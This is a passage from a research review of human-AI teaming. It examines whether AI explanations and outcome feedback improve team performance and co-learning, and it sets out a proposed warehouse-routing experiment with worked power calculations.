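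Giving explanations without feedback was associated with clearly negative synergy. With feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero. There is stronger evidence that feedback made a difference in studies with explanations, where the data were about 21 times as likely if it mattered as if it did not. There was no sign that feedback made a difference in studies without explanations.

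The main weakness is that none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may also have had easier tasks or better-matched partners. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the effect did not change. But only four of the studies with feedback listed in the supplement to their August 2026 version also gave explanations, which is too few to separate the effect of feedback from everything else those four had in common.

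One of the four is the Marvin experiment, which counts against the optimistic reading. All its participants received feedback, and the teams that saw only Marvin's confidence achieved synergy too. Explanations didn't significantly improve the results, so they can't be credited with the positive synergy. Supporters of the feedback theory could reply that 50 reviews were too few to learn from, or that people already knew from the confidence score when to be careful. Either could be right, but neither has direct experimental support.

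Outside those 74 studies, researchers have varied both feedback and explanation in the same experiment. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. People made their own predictions first and revised them after seeing an AI's. Some also saw which facts influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple, and half learned the outcome after each prediction.

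The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

weight of advice = (revised prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and moves to 70% has given the AI's prediction a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. Feedback raised this weight more reliably than explanations did, but neither improved accuracy much. With feedback, people sometimes moved past the AI's prediction or away from it. They were especially likely to go against the AI after a case where its prediction was worse than their own first guess.

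This result should lower expectations for feedback, but the study was a weak test of learning. People saw only ten scored couples in one session, and whether a couple wants a second date depends partly on luck. People reacted strongly to a single bad prediction, even though it is little evidence of how good an AI is. Longer practice might have helped them see a pattern.

### Few studies follow both partners over time

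Research on co-learning also has to show that the agent learned, and very few studies could. Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works in September 2026. Both partners adapted in seven of them, only the AI in eight, only the person in 12, and neither in the remaining 23, which had single-shot designs. Only 11 of the 50 followed the partners beyond a single episode. They selected works to cover the range of methods in the field, so these numbers are not precise estimates of how common each design is.

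Other reviews have found similar gaps. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experiments on human-AI teams and called for studies that follow teams over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term results on single tasks.

Moghaddam and Alipour recommend testing co-adaptation by keeping the same partners together for repeated episodes, comparing their performance in each episode with that of the better partner working alone, and tracking how reliance changes. These measures would show whether a partnership improves, but not whether explanations caused the improvement.

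### The missing experiment

To find out, researchers would have to vary explanation and feedback independently with a partner that learns. Suppose a person and a robot plan routes in a simulated warehouse. The robot proposes a route for each order, and the person accepts it or chooses another. The robot knows which aisles will soon be busy, and the person knows which floors get slippery, so each has something to teach. The researchers assign people at random to four groups:

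| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | Proposed route and confidence | The same, then the best route |
| **Explanation** | Proposed route, confidence and reason | The same, then the best route |

Every group sees the robot's confidence, as in the Marvin experiment, so any benefit of the reason is beyond what that simpler message provides. The robot learns only from the person's corrections, because if it also learned from the outcomes, it might improve just as fast with a person who taught it nothing. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received no feedback and showed no overall learning. The paper suggests comparing feedback about the right answer with feedback about the AI's accuracy. That comparison could come later, once researchers know that feedback matters.

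The experiment needs several sessions:

1. **Starting point.** The person and the robot each plan some routes alone, and then they begin to work together.
2. **Practice.** They work together in three more sessions. Each ends with a prediction test on new orders, with no explanations on the screen.
3. **Final round.** A week later, the researchers stop the robot from learning any further and turn off explanations and feedback for everyone. The partners plan routes in an unfamiliar part of the warehouse, and the person takes a last prediction test.
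4. **End point.** The person and the robot each work alone again.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used a similar sequence in a task where people judged images of cells. They practised with feedback, then worked with an AI, and finished without feedback. In the warehouse, the final round separates learning from following prompts, as turning off the messages would have done in the earthquake task. Some warm-up orders would also help, since people who are used to explanations may be confused at first without them.

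In the prediction test, the researchers should choose orders for which the robot takes each of four possible routes equally often. Someone who guesses will then get about five of 20 right, and has a 4% chance of getting nine or more. The test should include orders that the robot gets wrong, because the person most needs to foresee those.

Measuring overreliance takes many orders. If the robot is right 80% of the time, 30 orders include only six mistakes, and accepting one more of them raises a person's overreliance by 17 percentage points. Three practice sessions of 50 orders would include about 30 mistakes.

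The final tests, which the partners take alone, guard against a misleading gain. Moghaddam and Alipour warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the knowledge that made the person a useful partner. If the person's score alone falls from 70% to 65% while the team's score stays at 77%, the team's advantage over the person rises from 7 points to 12, although the team is no better and the person is worse.

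### Measuring what the agent learned

The researchers can test whether the corrections improved the robot's routes by saving a copy of its software after every session and running each copy on the same orders, with no person involved. The orders should include some unlike those the person corrected, such as one with a slippery floor in a different aisle.

Swapping partners can show how much of the team's improvement comes from each side. With invented scores, the results might be:

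| | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| **New person** | 60 | 66 |
| **Trained person** | 68 | 78 |

The person's learning adds 8 points with an untrained robot, and the robot's learning adds 6 points with a new person. Together these would raise the score to 74, but the trained pair reaches 78, so the other 4 points come from the combination. To test whether those 4 points depend on this particular pair, the researchers can match trained people with robots that other people trained. If the points disappear, the partners had adapted to each other's habits, and if they remain, the partners had learned something that works with any trained partner.

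The measures are most informative together:

| Result with explanations, compared with no explanations | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Higher ratings, but no better predictions | People like the explanations but have not learned from them |
| People accept more right and more wrong routes | The explanations persuade |
| Better predictions, but the same team score | People understand the robot, but this task doesn't reward it |
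| A better team score that disappears in the final round | The explanations work as prompts |
| The robot improves more, but people predict it no better | Explanations help people teach, but not learn |
| Better predictions and a better score in the final round, only with feedback | People need feedback to learn from explanations |

### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

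n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. If scores on the prediction test have a standard deviation of four orders, it means two more correct predictions out of 20. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63. A small correction, needed because the researchers must estimate the standard deviation from their own data, makes it 64.

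Most of the studies of live teamwork were much smaller. Fernandes and Sardinha, for example, could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

The question about feedback takes more people still. It asks whether explanations help *more* with feedback than without, so the researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own margin of error. This doubles the number of people needed in each group:

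| Size of the effect (d) | People per group to compare two groups | People per group to compare the effect of explanations with and without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | about 785 |
| 0.5 | 64 | about 126 |
| 0.8 | 26 | about 50 |

To detect a medium effect, the full experiment needs about 504 people who finish every session. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 630. Having each person plan more routes makes that person's score more precise, but it doesn't make up for having fewer people, because one person's 50 decisions all reflect the same habits.

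The researchers should also name their main outcome in advance. If they test five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. The final prediction test is the best main outcome for a study of learning, because a persuasive explanation or a better robot can't raise that score unless the person has learned how the robot behaves.

A laboratory that can test only 128 people should give everyone feedback and vary only the explanations. This design would not test the feedback theory, but it would resemble most lasting partnerships, in which people eventually see some of the results of their decisions. It would also show whether explanations help people learn under the conditions where Berger and colleagues expect the most benefit.
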